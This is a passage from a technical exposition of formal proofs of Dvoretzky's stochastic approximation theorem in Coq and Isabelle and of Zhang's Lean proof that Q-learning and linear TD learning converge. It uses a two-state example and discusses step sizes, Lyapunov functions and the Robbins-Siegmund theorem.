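and both terms are small when $k$ is large. For general $\beta_n$, one divides everything by the product $(1+\beta_1)\cdots(1+\beta_n)$, which has a finite limit. The proof then needs $\sum_n Z_n$ to stay convergent after the division. Vajjha and colleagues use a test due to Abel for this, and Chevallier uses Dirichlet's.

### A probability library for Coq

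CertRL's finite lists of weighted outcomes can't express Dvoretzky's theorem, because the theorem concerns infinite runs and noise with arbitrary distributions. When Vajjha and colleagues started, the Coq probability libraries mostly dealt with discrete distributions or lacked the results they needed, so they built a new library from σ-algebras upwards. They restricted it to probability measures to save work.

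They originally represented an event as a set with a separate proof that it belongs to the σ-algebra, but they had to pass these proofs around everywhere, so they packed the set and the proof into one object. They also had to extend an existing Coq library for limits to sequences with infinite terms, because limits of random variables can be infinite. The Coq function for expectation returns `None` when the positive and negative parts of a random variable both have infinite expectation, since the expectation then doesn't exist.

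Conditional expectation was the largest part of the work. Its definition lists the properties that $\mathbb E[Z \mid \mathcal F]$ must have, but doesn't guarantee that a random variable with these properties exists. Textbooks often prove existence with the Radon-Nikodym theorem. Vajjha and colleagues used geometry instead, because they could build on the theory of Hilbert spaces in Boldo and colleagues' Coq library.

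The random variables with a finite second moment form the space $L^2$, in which the squared distance between $Z$ and $U$ is $\mathbb E[(Z-U)^2]$. The $\mathcal F$-measurable ones form a subspace, and the conditional expectation of $Z$ given $\mathcal F$ is the orthogonal projection of $Z$ onto that subspace, which is the point in it closest to $Z$. In the example with "go", a prediction of the return that can depend only on the first attempt consists of two numbers, one for success and one for failure. The mean squared error is smallest when these are 18 and 14.73.

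Not every random variable with a finite expectation is in $L^2$, so for a non-negative $Z$ the library caps $Z$ at $n$, projects the capped variable, and takes the limit as $n$ grows. For a general $Z$, it does this for the positive and negative parts separately and subtracts the second limit from the first.

Random variables that differ only on an event of probability 0 count as the same point of $L^2$, so the library has to pick one representative. Because of this, even simple facts, such as the fact that a non-negative $Z$ has a non-negative conditional expectation, at first held only almost surely. Vajjha and colleagues adjusted the chosen representative so that these facts hold everywhere.

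The proof is classical. It relies on non-computable axioms for the real numbers and on a choice principle for the case distinction in du Bois-Reymond's theorem. Vajjha and colleagues don't know whether Dvoretzky's theorem has a constructive proof.

### Regular and extended versions

Derman and Sacks didn't specify whether $T_n$ is a fixed function of the earlier estimates or may be random, so Vajjha and colleagues proved both versions. The regular theorem is the one above. In the extended theorem, $T_n$ is any $\mathcal F_n$-measurable random variable, and $\alpha_n$, $\beta_n$ and $\gamma_n$ may differ from run to run, as long as the conditions on their limits and sums hold with probability 1. This is useful for Q-learning, where the step size for a table entry depends on when the agent visits it.

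Both versions are for real-valued $X_n$. The proof depends on this because it multiplies the noise by the sign of $T_n$, and a vector has no sign. Generalizations exist on paper. *On Dvoretzky Stochastic Approximation Theorems* (Venter, 1966) treats more general spaces, and Robbins and David Siegmund proved a version for Hilbert spaces by a different method, which Zhang's Lean proofs build on. A table of action values is a vector whose entries influence one another, so one cannot simply apply the Coq theorem to each entry separately.

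### The Isabelle version

Chevallier set out to prove that Q-learning converges and formalized Dvoretzky's theorem as the main step. Isabelle had measure theory and conditional expectation, but little about sequences of random variables. Chevallier added natural filtrations, in which $\mathcal F_n$ contains only the events determined by $X_0, \dots, X_n$, and a version of Kolmogorov's inequality for dependent variables. To prove du Bois-Reymond's theorem, Chevallier removed the zeros from the series, applied the theorem for positive terms, and put the zeros back, repeating the previous multiplier at each one.

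In the main Coq theorem, $T_n$ is a fixed function, as it is in Dvoretzky's main theorem. Random $T_n$ appear only in the last of Dvoretzky's five generalizations, although according to the thesis, the fixed $T_n$ is why the Coq theorem is not quite Dvoretzky's.

The Isabelle theorem has a more serious problem. Writing `F n` for the natural filtration and `Y n` for the noise, two of its hypotheses are

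```
Y n ∈ borel_measurable (F n)
AE x in M. real_cond_exp M (F n) (Y n) x = 0
```

The first hypothesis implies that $X_0, \dots, X_n$ determine the noise $Y_n$, so the conditional expectation of $Y_n$ given these values is $Y_n$ itself. The second hypothesis requires this expectation to be 0 almost surely. The theorem as printed in the thesis therefore covers only processes without noise. It doesn't apply to the running average, where $Y_n$ depends on a sample that arrives after $X_n$. The extended version in the thesis contains the same two hypotheses.

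The theorem is true, so checking its proof in Isabelle could not reveal the problem. The repair is probably small. The Coq version only requires the noise to be measurable one step later, which holds automatically because $Y_n = X_{n+1} - T_n$, so one could delete the first hypothesis. Chevallier's supporting theorem on the convergence of noise series already has the correct indices.

Two other hypotheses are stronger than in Coq. Chevallier assumes that every product of finitely many noise terms, with repetitions allowed, has a finite expectation, so every power of a noise term must have one too. Chevallier's reason is that a product of two integrable variables need not be integrable, but finite second moments would be enough for this proof, because $|uv| \le (u^2+v^2)/2$. The extended version also requires that every event of probability 1 contain a single run on which all the $\alpha_n$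 attain their largest values within that event. This fails, for example, if a coin toss decides which of two unequal values goes to $\alpha_1$ and which to $\alpha_2$.

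## Q-learning: from a general theorem to the algorithm

Both teams that formalized Dvoretzky's theorem wanted to use it to prove that Q-learning converges. Vajjha and colleagues planned in 2022 to complete such a proof, and in 2024 Chevallier described one as "very close". But the theorem is about a single real number, and Q-learning updates a table of numbers one entry at a time.

### Three updates by hand

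At step $t$ the agent takes action $A_t$ in state $S_t$, receives the reward $R_{t+1}$ and arrives in $S_{t+1}$. Q-learning then changes the entry for the pair $(S_t, A_t)$ and leaves all others alone:

$$q_{t+1}(S_t,A_t) = (1-\alpha_t)\,q_t(S_t,A_t) + \alpha_t\, y_t, \qquad\text{where}\qquad y_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma \max_b q_t(S_{t+1},b).$$

$y_t$ is the target and $\alpha_t$ is the step size, not the $\alpha_n$ of Dvoretzky's theorem. The two-state example has three entries, two for A and one for B. Suppose they all start at zero and the step size is 0.5. The agent stays in A once, tries "go" and fails, then tries "go" again and reaches B.

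| Transition | Target | "Stay" in A | "Go" in A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Stay", reward 1 | $1 + 0.9 \cdot 0 = 1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| "Go" fails, reward 0 | $0 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.45$ | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0 |
| "Go" succeeds, reward 0 | $0 + 0.9 \cdot 0 = 0$ | 0.5 | 0.1125 | 0 |

The successful attempt lowers the estimate for "go", because the agent has not yet learned that B is worth anything. The correct entries are 15.73, 16.36 and 20. B never leads back to A, so suppose from here on that someone occasionally moves the agent back to A, and that these moves do not count as transitions.

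### A step towards the Bellman operator, plus noise

For action values, the Bellman optimality operator is

$$(T_* q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) \max_b q(s',b).$$

The update of the visited entry $(s,a)$ is therefore

$$q_{t+1}(s,a) = q_t(s,a) + \alpha_t\big[(T_* q_t)(s,a) - q_t(s,a) + W_t\big],$$

$$W_t = \gamma\Big(\max_b q_t(S_{t+1},b) - \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\max_b q_t(s',b)\Big).$$

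Given the past and the chosen action, the next state has the distribution $p(\cdot \mid s,a)$, so $W_t$ has mean zero. The operator returns 0.225 in both "go" updates in the table. The noise is +0.225 after the failure and −0.225 after the success.

Jaakkola, Jordan and Singh (1993), in *On the Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Dynamic Programming Algorithms*, explain why this works better with action values than with state values. In the operator for action values, the maximum is inside the expectation, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate. For state values, the maximum is outside the expectation. Suppose an agent already had the correct state values, sampled one outcome of each action in A and took the larger target. "Stay" always gives 15.73, while "go" gives 18 or 14.73. The larger target is therefore 18 or 15.73, with an average of 16.86, so the agent would overestimate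 the value of A by 0.5 on average.

### Why one entry at a time is not enough

Suppose we apply Dvoretzky's theorem to each entry separately. Without the noise, the new error of the visited entry is at most

$$(1-\alpha_t)\,|q_t(s,a) - q^*(s,a)| + \alpha_t\gamma\,\|q_t - q^*\|,$$

where $\|q_t - q^*\|$ is the largest error anywhere in the table. Dvoretzky's inequality, by contrast, has to bound the new error by the old error of the same entry. Take a table in which both entries for A are correct and the entry for B is still 0. The average target for "go" is then 7.36, and with a step size of 0.5 the estimate falls on average from 16.36 to 11.86. The inequality tolerates a new error of this kind only up to an allowance that shrinks to zero, and to show that the allowance shrinks one needs to know that the entry for B converges.

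In this small example, one could deal with B first because its value depends only on itself. When every state can reach every other, there is no entry to start from, and the argument becomes circular.

Versions of the theorem for vectors do not immediately help either. In *Asynchronous Stochastic Approximation and Q-Learning*, Tsitsiklis (1994) explains that a classical method is to show that a smooth measure of the error, such as the Euclidean distance, falls on average. But the Bellman operator is a contraction only when the error is measured by its largest entry. For example, suppose the entries for "stay", "go" and B are too high by 0.5, 1 and 2. If all three move a tenth of the way towards $T_* q$, the errors become 0.54, 1.035 and 1.98. The largest error falls, but the sum of the squares rises from 5.25 to 5.28.

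Q-learning does not even update all three entries at once. If the largest error belongs to a state-action pair that the agent doesn't visit, that error doesn't change. Another classical method compares the estimates with a differential equation, but to use it Tsitsiklis would have had to assume that the agent visits each pair with a well-defined long-run frequency.

### The proofs from the 1990s

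Watkins and Dayan gave the first detailed convergence proof in *Q-Learning* (1992). It uses an artificial decision process, which Chevallier describes as a deck of cards. Each card records one transition and its step size, with the latest on top. To play an action in a state, the player goes down the deck and throws away every card for a different state-action pair. A matching card is replayed with a probability equal to its step size. When a card is replayed, the player gets the recorded reward, moves to the recorded next state and continues with the cards below. At the bottom of the deck, the player gets the initial estimate.

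The optimal values of this game equal the Q-learning estimates. In the example above, a player who chooses "go" in A replays the top card with probability 0.5 and lands in B, where no card matches and the payoff is 0. With probability 0.25, the player instead replays the failed attempt, returns to A with one card left and can earn 0.5 there by choosing "stay". The value is $0.25 \cdot 0.9 \cdot 0.5 = 0.1125$, as in the table. The rest of the proof shows that the game becomes increasingly like the real process as the deck grows.

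Chevallier decided against formalizing this proof. The card game has infinitely many states even when the original MDP is finite, so formalizing it would have required extending the Isabelle library, and the game has no use outside this proof.

Jaakkola and colleagues instead split the error $q_t - q^*$ into two tables, $\delta_t$ and $w_t$, with $w_0 = 0$. For the visited entry, the updates are

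$$w_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,w_t + \alpha_t W_t, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_t)\,\delta_t + \alpha_t\,(T_* q_t - q^*).$$

No entry of $w$ appears in the update of another entry. Dvoretzky's extended theorem therefore applies to each one separately and shows that $w$ goes to zero, provided the variance of the noise is bounded. The other table has no noise of its own, and the contraction property gives

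$$|(T_* q_t - q^*)(s,a)| \le \gamma\,(\|\delta_t\| + \|w_t\|).$$

Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and all entries of $w$ stay below $\varepsilon$ from some time on. Whenever $\|\delta_t\|$ is above $9\varepsilon$, the right-hand side is smaller than $\|\delta_t\|$, so the updates pull the largest entries of $\delta$ down. They end up at about $9\varepsilon$ or less, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like.

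Tsitsiklis proves convergence with a sequence of shrinking bounds. If every error is at most $D$ from some time on, the average target of every update has an error of at most $\gamma D$. The bound for a single entry starts at $D$ and moves a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the way to $\gamma D$ at every visit. If the entry's step sizes add up to infinity, this bound converges to $\gamma D$, while the accumulated noise goes to zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, all errors therefore eventually stay below $0.91D$, and the argument repeats with this smaller bound. If the errors are at most 20, they later stay below 18.2, then below 16.56, and so on. The times at which the errors fall below these bounds for good differ from run to run.

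Both proofs also have to show that the estimates stay bounded, because the size of the noise depends on them. This is hard when rewards are random and unbounded, as Tsitsiklis allows, but a formal proof for finite MDPs with fixed rewards can use a simpler argument. If no reward exceeds $R$ in absolute value and no step size exceeds 1, table entries that start between $-R/(1-\gamma)$ and $R/(1-\gamma)$ stay in that range, because every target also lies in it.

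Tsitsiklis's theorem also covers parallel computers that work with outdated entries, and some problems without discounting, such as finding the shortest path through a network whose travel times are random and unknown. More important for a learning agent, the theorem allows step sizes to depend on the past. When an agent chooses actions from experience, the entry that changes at step $t$ is random. According to Tsitsiklis, the proof by Watkins and Dayan implicitly assumes that each pair's step sizes are fixed in advance, which rules out such an agent.

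### Step sizes by visit and by global time

Let $\alpha_t(s,a)$ be the step size at time $t$ if the agent updates the pair $(s,a)$ then, and 0 otherwise. Jaakkola and colleagues and Tsitsiklis both assume, for every pair, that

$$\sum_t \alpha_t(s,a) = \infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t \alpha_t(s,a)^2 < \infty$$

with probability 1. How hard this is to verify depends on how the algorithm chooses its steps.

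One option is to count the visits to each pair and use the step size $1/k$ at the $k$-th visit. Every pair that the agent visits infinitely often then receives the whole sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, and both conditions hold. The other option is a global schedule, such as $1/t$ at time $t$ for whichever pair the agent visits. The sum of the squares is still finite, because each pair receives only some of the terms of a convergent series, but the sum of the steps themselves may also be finite, which violates the first condition. For example, a pair visited only at times 2, 4, 8, 16, … receives the steps 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, …, which add up to 1.

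Suppose B is such a pair in the two-state example, with an initial estimate of 0. Each update multiplies the error by $1 - 0.1\,\alpha_t$, because the target includes 0.9 times the old estimate. The product of all these factors is about 0.903, so the estimate never exceeds 1.94, although the correct value is 20. With step sizes based on visit counts, the estimate would slowly converge to 20 over the same infinite sequence of visits.

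Zhang notes that early work on Q-learning used visit counts, but that practitioners and modern textbooks rarely do. Convergence is easier to prove with visit counts, but the proof then applies to a version of the algorithm that few people run.

Visits as rare as the powers of 2 are not typical. Consider an agent with a fixed, possibly randomized policy under which every pair can lead to every other. There are then a number $N$ and a probability $p > 0$ such that, wherever the agent is, it visits the given pair within the next $N$ steps with probability at least $p$. Cut time into blocks of $N$ steps and let $c_m$ be the smallest step size in block $m$. If the step sizes never increase, the $c_m$ still add up to infinity. Let $I_m$ be 1 if the agent visits the pair in block $m$ and 0 otherwise, and let $P_m \ge p$ be the probability of such a visit given everything before the block. The steps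 that the pair receives add up to at least

$$\sum_m c_m I_m = \sum_m c_m P_m + \sum_m c_m (I_m - P_m).$$

The first sum on the right is infinite. The second sum converges with probability 1, by the same theorem on noise series that the Derman-Sacks proof uses, because its terms have mean zero given the past and their variances have a finite sum. The left-hand side is therefore infinite with probability 1.

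### How close the Isabelle proof was

Chevallier defined Q-learning in Isabelle with a global schedule. The definition assumes that every step size is between 0 and 1, and that

```
∀ε. ∃N. ∀n≥N. (∑i≤n. α i) > ε
summable (λt. (α t)²)
```

These lines state the Robbins-Monro condition for the whole sequence of step sizes. Chevallier presents them as the assumptions of the proof by Jaakkola and colleagues, but in that proof the condition must hold for each state-action pair separately. Zhang objects to this difference and writes that with visit counts, convergence would follow easily from Dvoretzky's theorem. For Chevallier's algorithm, one must also prove that each pair's step sizes add up to infinity almost surely. Zhang considers this true under moderate assumptions but "highly nontrivial to formalize", especially because Chevallier's development has no probability measure on runs.

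The lack of a probability measure on runs is a problem even when the step sizes are suitable. Chevallier defines a valid path as any sequence of state-action pairs that the MDP permits, and a function computes the estimates along such a path. On one valid path, an agent in A alternates between "stay" and "go", and every "go" fails. With a schedule such as $1/(t+2)$, the step sizes for each pair sum to infinity, but the estimates converge to 10 for "stay" and 9 for "go", the correct values for an MDP in which "go" always fails. This path has probability 0, so it does not contradict the convergence theorem, but it shows that the theorem's conclusion cannot hold on every valid path. Stating that such exceptions have probability 0 requires a measure on runs.

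Zhang is right about the gap but makes the version with counters sound easier than it is. One still has to prove that the agent almost surely visits every pair infinitely often, which also requires a measure on runs, and to formalize the argument with the two tables, because Dvoretzky's theorem handles only the noise. The Isabelle version of that theorem, as printed in the thesis, must also be repaired before it applies to noisy processes.

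Still, all of this looks achievable. Hölzl's Isabelle library already contains a measure on the runs of an MDP, and Chevallier proved the theorem on noise series that the block argument needs. The work remaining in 2024 was a sizeable project rather than a short corollary.

### The state of the Coq proof

The Coq version of Dvoretzky's theorem needs no changes, and its extended form works for the argument by Jaakkola and colleagues even when visits to state-action pairs are random. The 2022 paper does not go on to formalize that argument.

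It is unclear whether anyone has since finished the proof in Coq. Zhang wrote in November 2025 that no earlier work had formalized the derivation of Q-learning's convergence from Dvoretzky's theorem. But Zhang cites the Coq group's papers from 2021 and 2022, which would not cover later additions to the code. IBM describes its FormalML repository as an active research project, and the repository's front page does not list the theorems it contains. Zhang's own proof, in Lean, uses the global schedule and does not rely on Dvoretzky's theorem.

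## Q-learning and linear TD learning from one continuing run, in Lean

Zhang's Lean development proves that Q-learning with a global schedule of step sizes converges almost surely to $q^*$ when all the data come from one uninterrupted run. This was the goal that the Coq and Isabelle teams had set themselves. The development, about 10,000 lines long, also proves a matching theorem for linear TD learning, which Dvoretzky's theorem cannot handle. Zhang released the work in November 2025 and published it in the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* in 2026.

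### Repairing the two-state example

The theorems do not apply to the two-state example because the agent never leaves B. The simplest fix is to make B lead back to A with probability 0.1 at every step, while still giving a reward of 2. The optimal values are then 14.06 for A and 17.19 for B. "Go" is still the better action in A, but only slightly, because "stay" is now worth 13.66.

Zhang's MDPs have the same actions in every state, so B also needs both actions, and we can give them identical effects. The table of action values then has four entries. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin to choose each action. It moves from A to B with probability 0.25 and from B to A with probability 0.1, so in the long run it spends 2/7 of its time in A and 5/7 in B. The agent can now reach every state-action pair from every other. The chain is also aperiodic, because the agent can stay in the same state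 from one step to the next.

### Linear TD and its fixed point

Linear TD describes each state $s$ by a vector of features $x(s)$ and estimates its value at time $t$ as $\hat v_t(s) = x(s)^\top w_t$, where $w_t$ is a vector of weights. After each transition it changes the weights:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t\,\delta_t\,x(S_t), \qquad\text{where}\qquad \delta_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma\,\hat v_t(S_{t+1}) - \hat v_t(S_t).$$

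The number $\delta_t$ is the target minus the old estimate. If it is positive, the update raises the estimates for the state the agent just left and for states with similar features.

To find out where this leads, let $P$ be the transition matrix under the policy, $r$ its reward vector, $X$ the matrix with one row of features per state, and $D$ the diagonal matrix of the long-run fractions of time $d(s)$. If $w$ stayed fixed, the average update without the step size would be $Aw + b$, where

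$$A = X^\top D(\gamma P - I)X, \qquad b = X^\top D\, r.$$

The average update is zero at $w_* = -A^{-1}b$, the TD fixed point.

For example, suppose the policy in the repaired example always chooses "go", and there is a single feature that is 1 in A and 2 in B. The agent now spends 1/6 of its time in A and 5/6 in B, so $A = -0.425$, $b = 3.33$ and $w_* = 7.84$. The estimates are 7.84 for A and 15.69 for B, while the true values are 14.06 and 17.19. No single weight can match both values, but a weight of 8.85 would give the smallest average squared error over the states the agent visits. If every state has a feature of its own, linear TD is the same as TD with a table, and $w_*$ contains the exact values. In general, even when the weights converge to $w_*$, the accuracy of the estimates depends on the features.

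### What the two theorems assume

The conclusion for Q-learning in Lean is

```
∀ᵐ ω ∂ spec.MRP.markov_samples,
  Tendsto (fun n => q n ω) atTop (𝓝 spec.optimal_q)
```

In words, for almost every run `ω`, the estimates `q n ω` tend to $q^*$ as `n` goes to infinity. The theorem for linear TD has the same form. The table lists the hypotheses of both theorems.

| | Q-learning | Linear TD |
|---|---|---|
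| States and actions | Finitely many | Finitely many |
| Data | One run under a fixed behaviour policy | One run under the policy whose values it estimates |
| Must be irreducible and aperiodic | The chain of state-action pairs | The chain of states |
| Step size at time $t$ | $1/(t+2)^\nu$ with $2/3 < \nu < 1$ | The same |
| Reward | $r(s,a)$, without noise | The policy's average reward in the current state |
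| Features | None | Linearly independent |
| Limit | $q^*$ | $w_*$ |

The condition on the chain is stricter for Q-learning, where the behaviour policy has to try every action in every state. An agent that always chooses "go" satisfies the condition for linear TD but not for Q-learning.

Linear independence means that no feature is a weighted sum of the others, or equivalently that $X$ has full column rank. If a feature were redundant, many weight vectors would give the same estimates, and $A$ would have no inverse.

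The line about rewards contains a small idealization. In A, an agent that tosses a coin to choose its action receives 1 when it stays and 0 when it goes, but the linear TD theorem uses the average reward, 0.5, each time. Zhang took this convention from the classic paper proof by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. It makes no difference for a policy that never randomizes.

The step sizes must follow one exact formula, which excludes even $1/(t+2)$ because $\nu$ must be strictly below 1. Zhang also proves versions for independent samples, which allow any step sizes that satisfy the Robbins-Monro condition. For linear TD, each of these samples is a state drawn from the stationary distribution and a random successor. A learning agent normally can't obtain such samples, because it doesn't know the stationary distribution and can't jump to a state of its choice.

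### A measure on infinite runs

The probability measure that defines "almost every run" comes from the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, as in Hölzl's Isabelle library. *A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) describes how the theorem became part of Lean's library.

Multiplying one-step probabilities determines the probability of every event that depends on finitely many steps. Extending these probabilities to all events requires showing that if $E_1 \supseteq E_2 \supseteq \dots$ each depend on finitely many steps and no run belongs to all of them, then their probabilities tend to 0.

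Suppose instead that every $E_n$ has probability at least $\varepsilon > 0$. The probability of $E_n$ is the average, over the first step, of its probability given that step. These conditional probabilities can only fall as $n$ grows, so taking the limit gives a single first step after which every $E_n$ still has probability at least $\varepsilon$. The same argument gives a second step, a third, and so on. Each $E_n$ depends on only finitely many steps, and once those are fixed, its probability is either 0 or 1. It is at least $\varepsilon$, so it is 1. The resulting run therefore belongs to every $E_n$, a contradiction.

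The proof is short on paper, but its notation caused trouble in Lean. Mathematicians write $X \times Y \times Z$ without brackets, but in Lean $(X \times Y) \times Z$ and $X \times (Y \times Z)$ are different types, and a statement about one can't be applied to the other without an explicit conversion. The theorem chains arbitrarily many steps, so the problem arises even in stating it. Hölzl's version avoids some of these difficulties by using the same space at every step. Marion's allows a different space at each step and also gives the distribution of the rest of the run after any finite history. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (2025) applies it to optimization algorithms that choose each query using all earlier noisy answers.

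Zhang needs only the special case of a Markov chain. The linear TD update depends on two successive states, so Zhang builds a chain whose states are pairs $(S_t, S_{t+1})$, where each pair begins with the second state of the previous pair. For Q-learning, the chain's states are pairs of successive state-action pairs. The Q-learning update does not use the second action, but including it allows both algorithms to share one proof.

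### How a run forgets its start

The proof also needs the chain to mix, which means that the influence of the current state fades. In the repaired example with coin tosses, an agent that starts in A is there $n$ steps later with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{7} + \tfrac{5}{7}\cdot 0.65^n.$$

After ten steps this is 0.295, compared with a long-run value of 0.286.

Zhang derives such a bound for every finite chain that is irreducible and aperiodic. The proof starts with the possible return times to a state. They are closed under addition, because two returns can follow one another, and aperiodicity means that their greatest common divisor is 1. A set of whole numbers with these properties contains all sufficiently large numbers. For example, sums of 3s and 5s give every number from 8 on. So for some $N$, the chain can get from any state to any other in exactly $N$ steps.

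The rows of the matrix $P^N$ therefore overlap, in the sense that there are an $\varepsilon > 0$ and a fixed distribution $\nu$ with $P^N(i,j) \ge \varepsilon\,\nu(j)$ for all states $i$ and $j$. (This $\nu$ is not the exponent of the step size.) This is Doeblin's condition. Wherever the process is, its position $N$ steps later is, with probability $\varepsilon$, a draw from $\nu$ that doesn't depend on where it started. Applying $P^N$ therefore multiplies the distance between two distributions by at most $1-\varepsilon$. By Banach's theorem, there is a unique stationary distribution, and all starting distributions converge to it geometrically. In the example, $N = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.35$, which gives the factor 0.65.

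### Drift and two kinds of noise

Both algorithms have the form

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha_t\big(F(w_t, Y_{t+1}) - w_t\big),$$

where $Y_{t+1}$ is the latest sample. Let $f(w)$ be the average of $F(w,\cdot)$ under the stationary distribution. The update is then a step of size $\alpha_t$ along the drift $f(w_t) - w_t$, plus noise.

For Q-learning, $f$ moves each entry part of the way towards the Bellman operator, in proportion to how often the agent visits the pair:

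$$f(q)(s,a) = q(s,a) + d(s,a)\,\big[(T_* q)(s,a) - q(s,a)\big].$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the long-run fraction of time that the agent spends on the pair. Since $T_*$ contracts with factor $\gamma$, the error of an entry after this move is at most $1 - (1-\gamma)\,d(s,a)$ times the largest error in the table. The rarest pair gives the weakest bound, so

$$\|f(q) - q^*\|_\infty \le \kappa\,\|q - q^*\|_\infty, \qquad \kappa = 1 - (1-\gamma)\min_{s,a} d(s,a).$$

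In the repaired example the rarest pairs are the two in A, with $d = 1/7$, which gives $\kappa \approx 0.986$.

The proofs from the 1990s put the agent's visits into each pair's step sizes, and the remaining noise has mean zero given the past. Here the visits are part of the noise, so its mean given the past isn't zero. The drift is based on the agent being in A 2/7 of the time, but an agent in A now will still be there at the next step with probability 0.75.

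Zhang first proves a theorem for a more convenient process,

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + \alpha_n\big(f(x_n) - x_n\big) + e_{1,n+1} + e_{2,n+1},$$

with two kinds of noise. The first, $e_1$, may be as large as a constant times $\alpha_n(1+\|x_n\|)$, but it must have mean zero given the past. The second, $e_2$, may have any mean but is at most a constant times $\alpha_n^2(1+\|x_n\|)$. Both may grow with the estimates, so the proof doesn't need to know in advance that the estimates stay bounded. With independent samples, all the noise is of the first kind and this theorem is enough.

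### Lyapunov functions

The estimates form a vector, while the convergence theorem that Zhang wants to use is about a single number. A Lyapunov function $\phi$ provides that number. It measures the size of the error $x_n - x_*$, where $x_*$ is the fixed point of $f$. It must be smooth and behave like a squared norm, and the drift must reduce it at a fixed rate $\eta > 0$:

$$\langle \nabla\phi(x - x_*),\, f(x) - x\rangle \le -\eta\,\phi(x - x_*).$$

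Half the squared Euclidean distance works for linear TD. Its drift is $Aw + b = A(w - w_*)$, so it is enough that $u^\top A u$ is negative for every non-zero $u$. Let $v = Xu$ and $\|v\|_D^2 = \sum_s d(s)\,v(s)^2$. Taking the expected next value cannot increase this norm, $\|Pv\|_D \le \|v\|_D$, because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares and because $d$ is stationary under $P$. Hence

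$$u^\top A u = \gamma\, v^\top D P v - v^\top D v \le -(1-\gamma)\,\|v\|_D^2.$$

Irreducibility makes every $d(s)$ positive, and linearly independent features ensure that $v$ is not zero. The argument would fail if the data came from another policy, since $d$ would then not be stationary under $P$.

Euclidean distance doesn't work for Q-learning because a step towards the Bellman operator can increase it, as in the earlier example with errors of 0.5, 1 and 2. The largest error does fall, but the maximum is not a smooth function. Zhang instead uses the $p$-norm $\|x\|_p = (\sum_i |x_i|^p)^{1/p}$, which is smooth enough for every $p \ge 2$ and approaches the maximum as $p$ grows. In the example, $p = 4$ is large enough, because the sum of the fourth powers falls from 17.06 to 16.60.

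How large must $p$ be in general? Let $e = q - q^*$ and let $n$ be the number of state-action pairs. A vector with $n$ entries satisfies $\|x\|_\infty \le \|x\|_p \le n^{1/p}\|x\|_\infty$. With Hölder's inequality for the first step,

$$\big\langle \nabla \tfrac12\|e\|_p^2,\, f(q) - q\big\rangle \le \|e\|_p\,\|f(q)-q^*\|_p - \|e\|_p^2 \le -\big(1 - \kappa\, n^{1/p}\big)\|e\|_p^2.$$

The last bracket has to be positive, which requires

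$$p > \frac{\ln n}{-\ln\kappa}.$$

In the repaired example, with four pairs, $p$ must be above 96. With 100 pairs and $\kappa = 0.999$, it must exceed about 4,600. These assumptions are not extreme, because $\gamma = 0.9$ gives $\kappa = 0.999$ when the agent visits all 100 pairs equally often, and less even visits would raise $\kappa$.

The algorithm never computes this norm, so a large $p$ doesn't slow it down. A large $p$ does make the constants in the proof very poor, but this is harmless in a theorem that establishes only convergence. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates and Concentration of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Xie and colleagues, 2024), the source of much of Zhang's argument, smooths the maximum norm with the Moreau envelope instead.

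### The Robbins-Siegmund theorem

Substituting the update into the smoothness condition for $\phi$ gives an inequality for almost every run. From some step on,

$$\phi(x_{n+1}-x_*) \le (1 - C_1\alpha_n)\,\phi(x_n-x_*) + \langle\nabla\phi(x_n-x_*),\, e_{1,n+1}\rangle + C_2\,\alpha_n^2.$$

The middle term has mean zero given the past. Write $z_n = \phi(x_n - x_*)$ and $T_n = C_1\alpha_n$. Taking conditional expectations then leaves

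$$\mathbb E[z_{n+1} \mid \mathcal F_n] \le (1 - T_n)\,z_n + C\,T_n^2.$$

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value, like a gambler's fortune at unfavourable odds. Without the last term, $z_n$ would be a supermartingale. Herbert Robbins and David Siegmund proved in 1971 that such "almost supermartingales" still converge if the extra terms have a finite sum. Zhang formalizes the special case above, proving that if the $z_n$ are non-negative and integrable and the $T_n$ satisfy the Robbins-Monro condition, then $z_n$ goes to zero almost surely.

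This case follows quickly from the standard fact that a non-negative supermartingale converges. Add to $z_n$ all the extra terms that are still to come:

$$u_n = z_n + C\sum_{k\ge n} T_k^2, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \mathbb E[u_{n+1}\mid\mathcal F_n] \le u_n - T_n z_n.$$

Hence $u_n$ is a supermartingale and converges. The added sum tends to zero, so $z_n$ converges to the same limit. Taking expectations and summing over $n$ also shows that $\sum_n T_n z_n$ is finite almost surely. Since $\sum_n T_n$ is infinite, a positive limit of $z_n$ would make this sum infinite, so the limit is zero. *Central Limit Theorem for Two-Time-Scale Approximate Distributionally Robust RL* (2026) uses the theorem in the same way for another learning algorithm.

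The extra terms have to be of order $T_n^2$, because if they were $C\,T_n$, the inequality would allow $z_n$ to stay at $C$ forever. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) deals with algorithms for which only the squares of the extra terms have a finite sum.

### Anchor times

Samples from one run do not fit this scheme yet, because their noise has a non-zero mean and is of order $\alpha_t$, which is too large for the second kind of noise. Qian and colleagues solve this by looking at the estimates only at certain times $t_0 < t_1 < t_2 < \dots$, called anchors, and they call the estimates at these times the skeleton. From one anchor to the next, the algorithm takes one big step of size $\beta_m$, the sum of the step sizes between the two anchors.

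Take $\nu = 0.8$ and let the anchors be the square numbers. The block that begins at $100^2 = 10{,}000$ has 201 updates with step sizes of about 0.00063, so $\beta_{100} \approx 0.126$. In general, $\beta_m$ is about $2/m^{0.6}$. The sum of the $\beta_m$ diverges and the sum of their squares converges, so the skeleton satisfies the Robbins-Monro condition.

The noise in a block has three sources.

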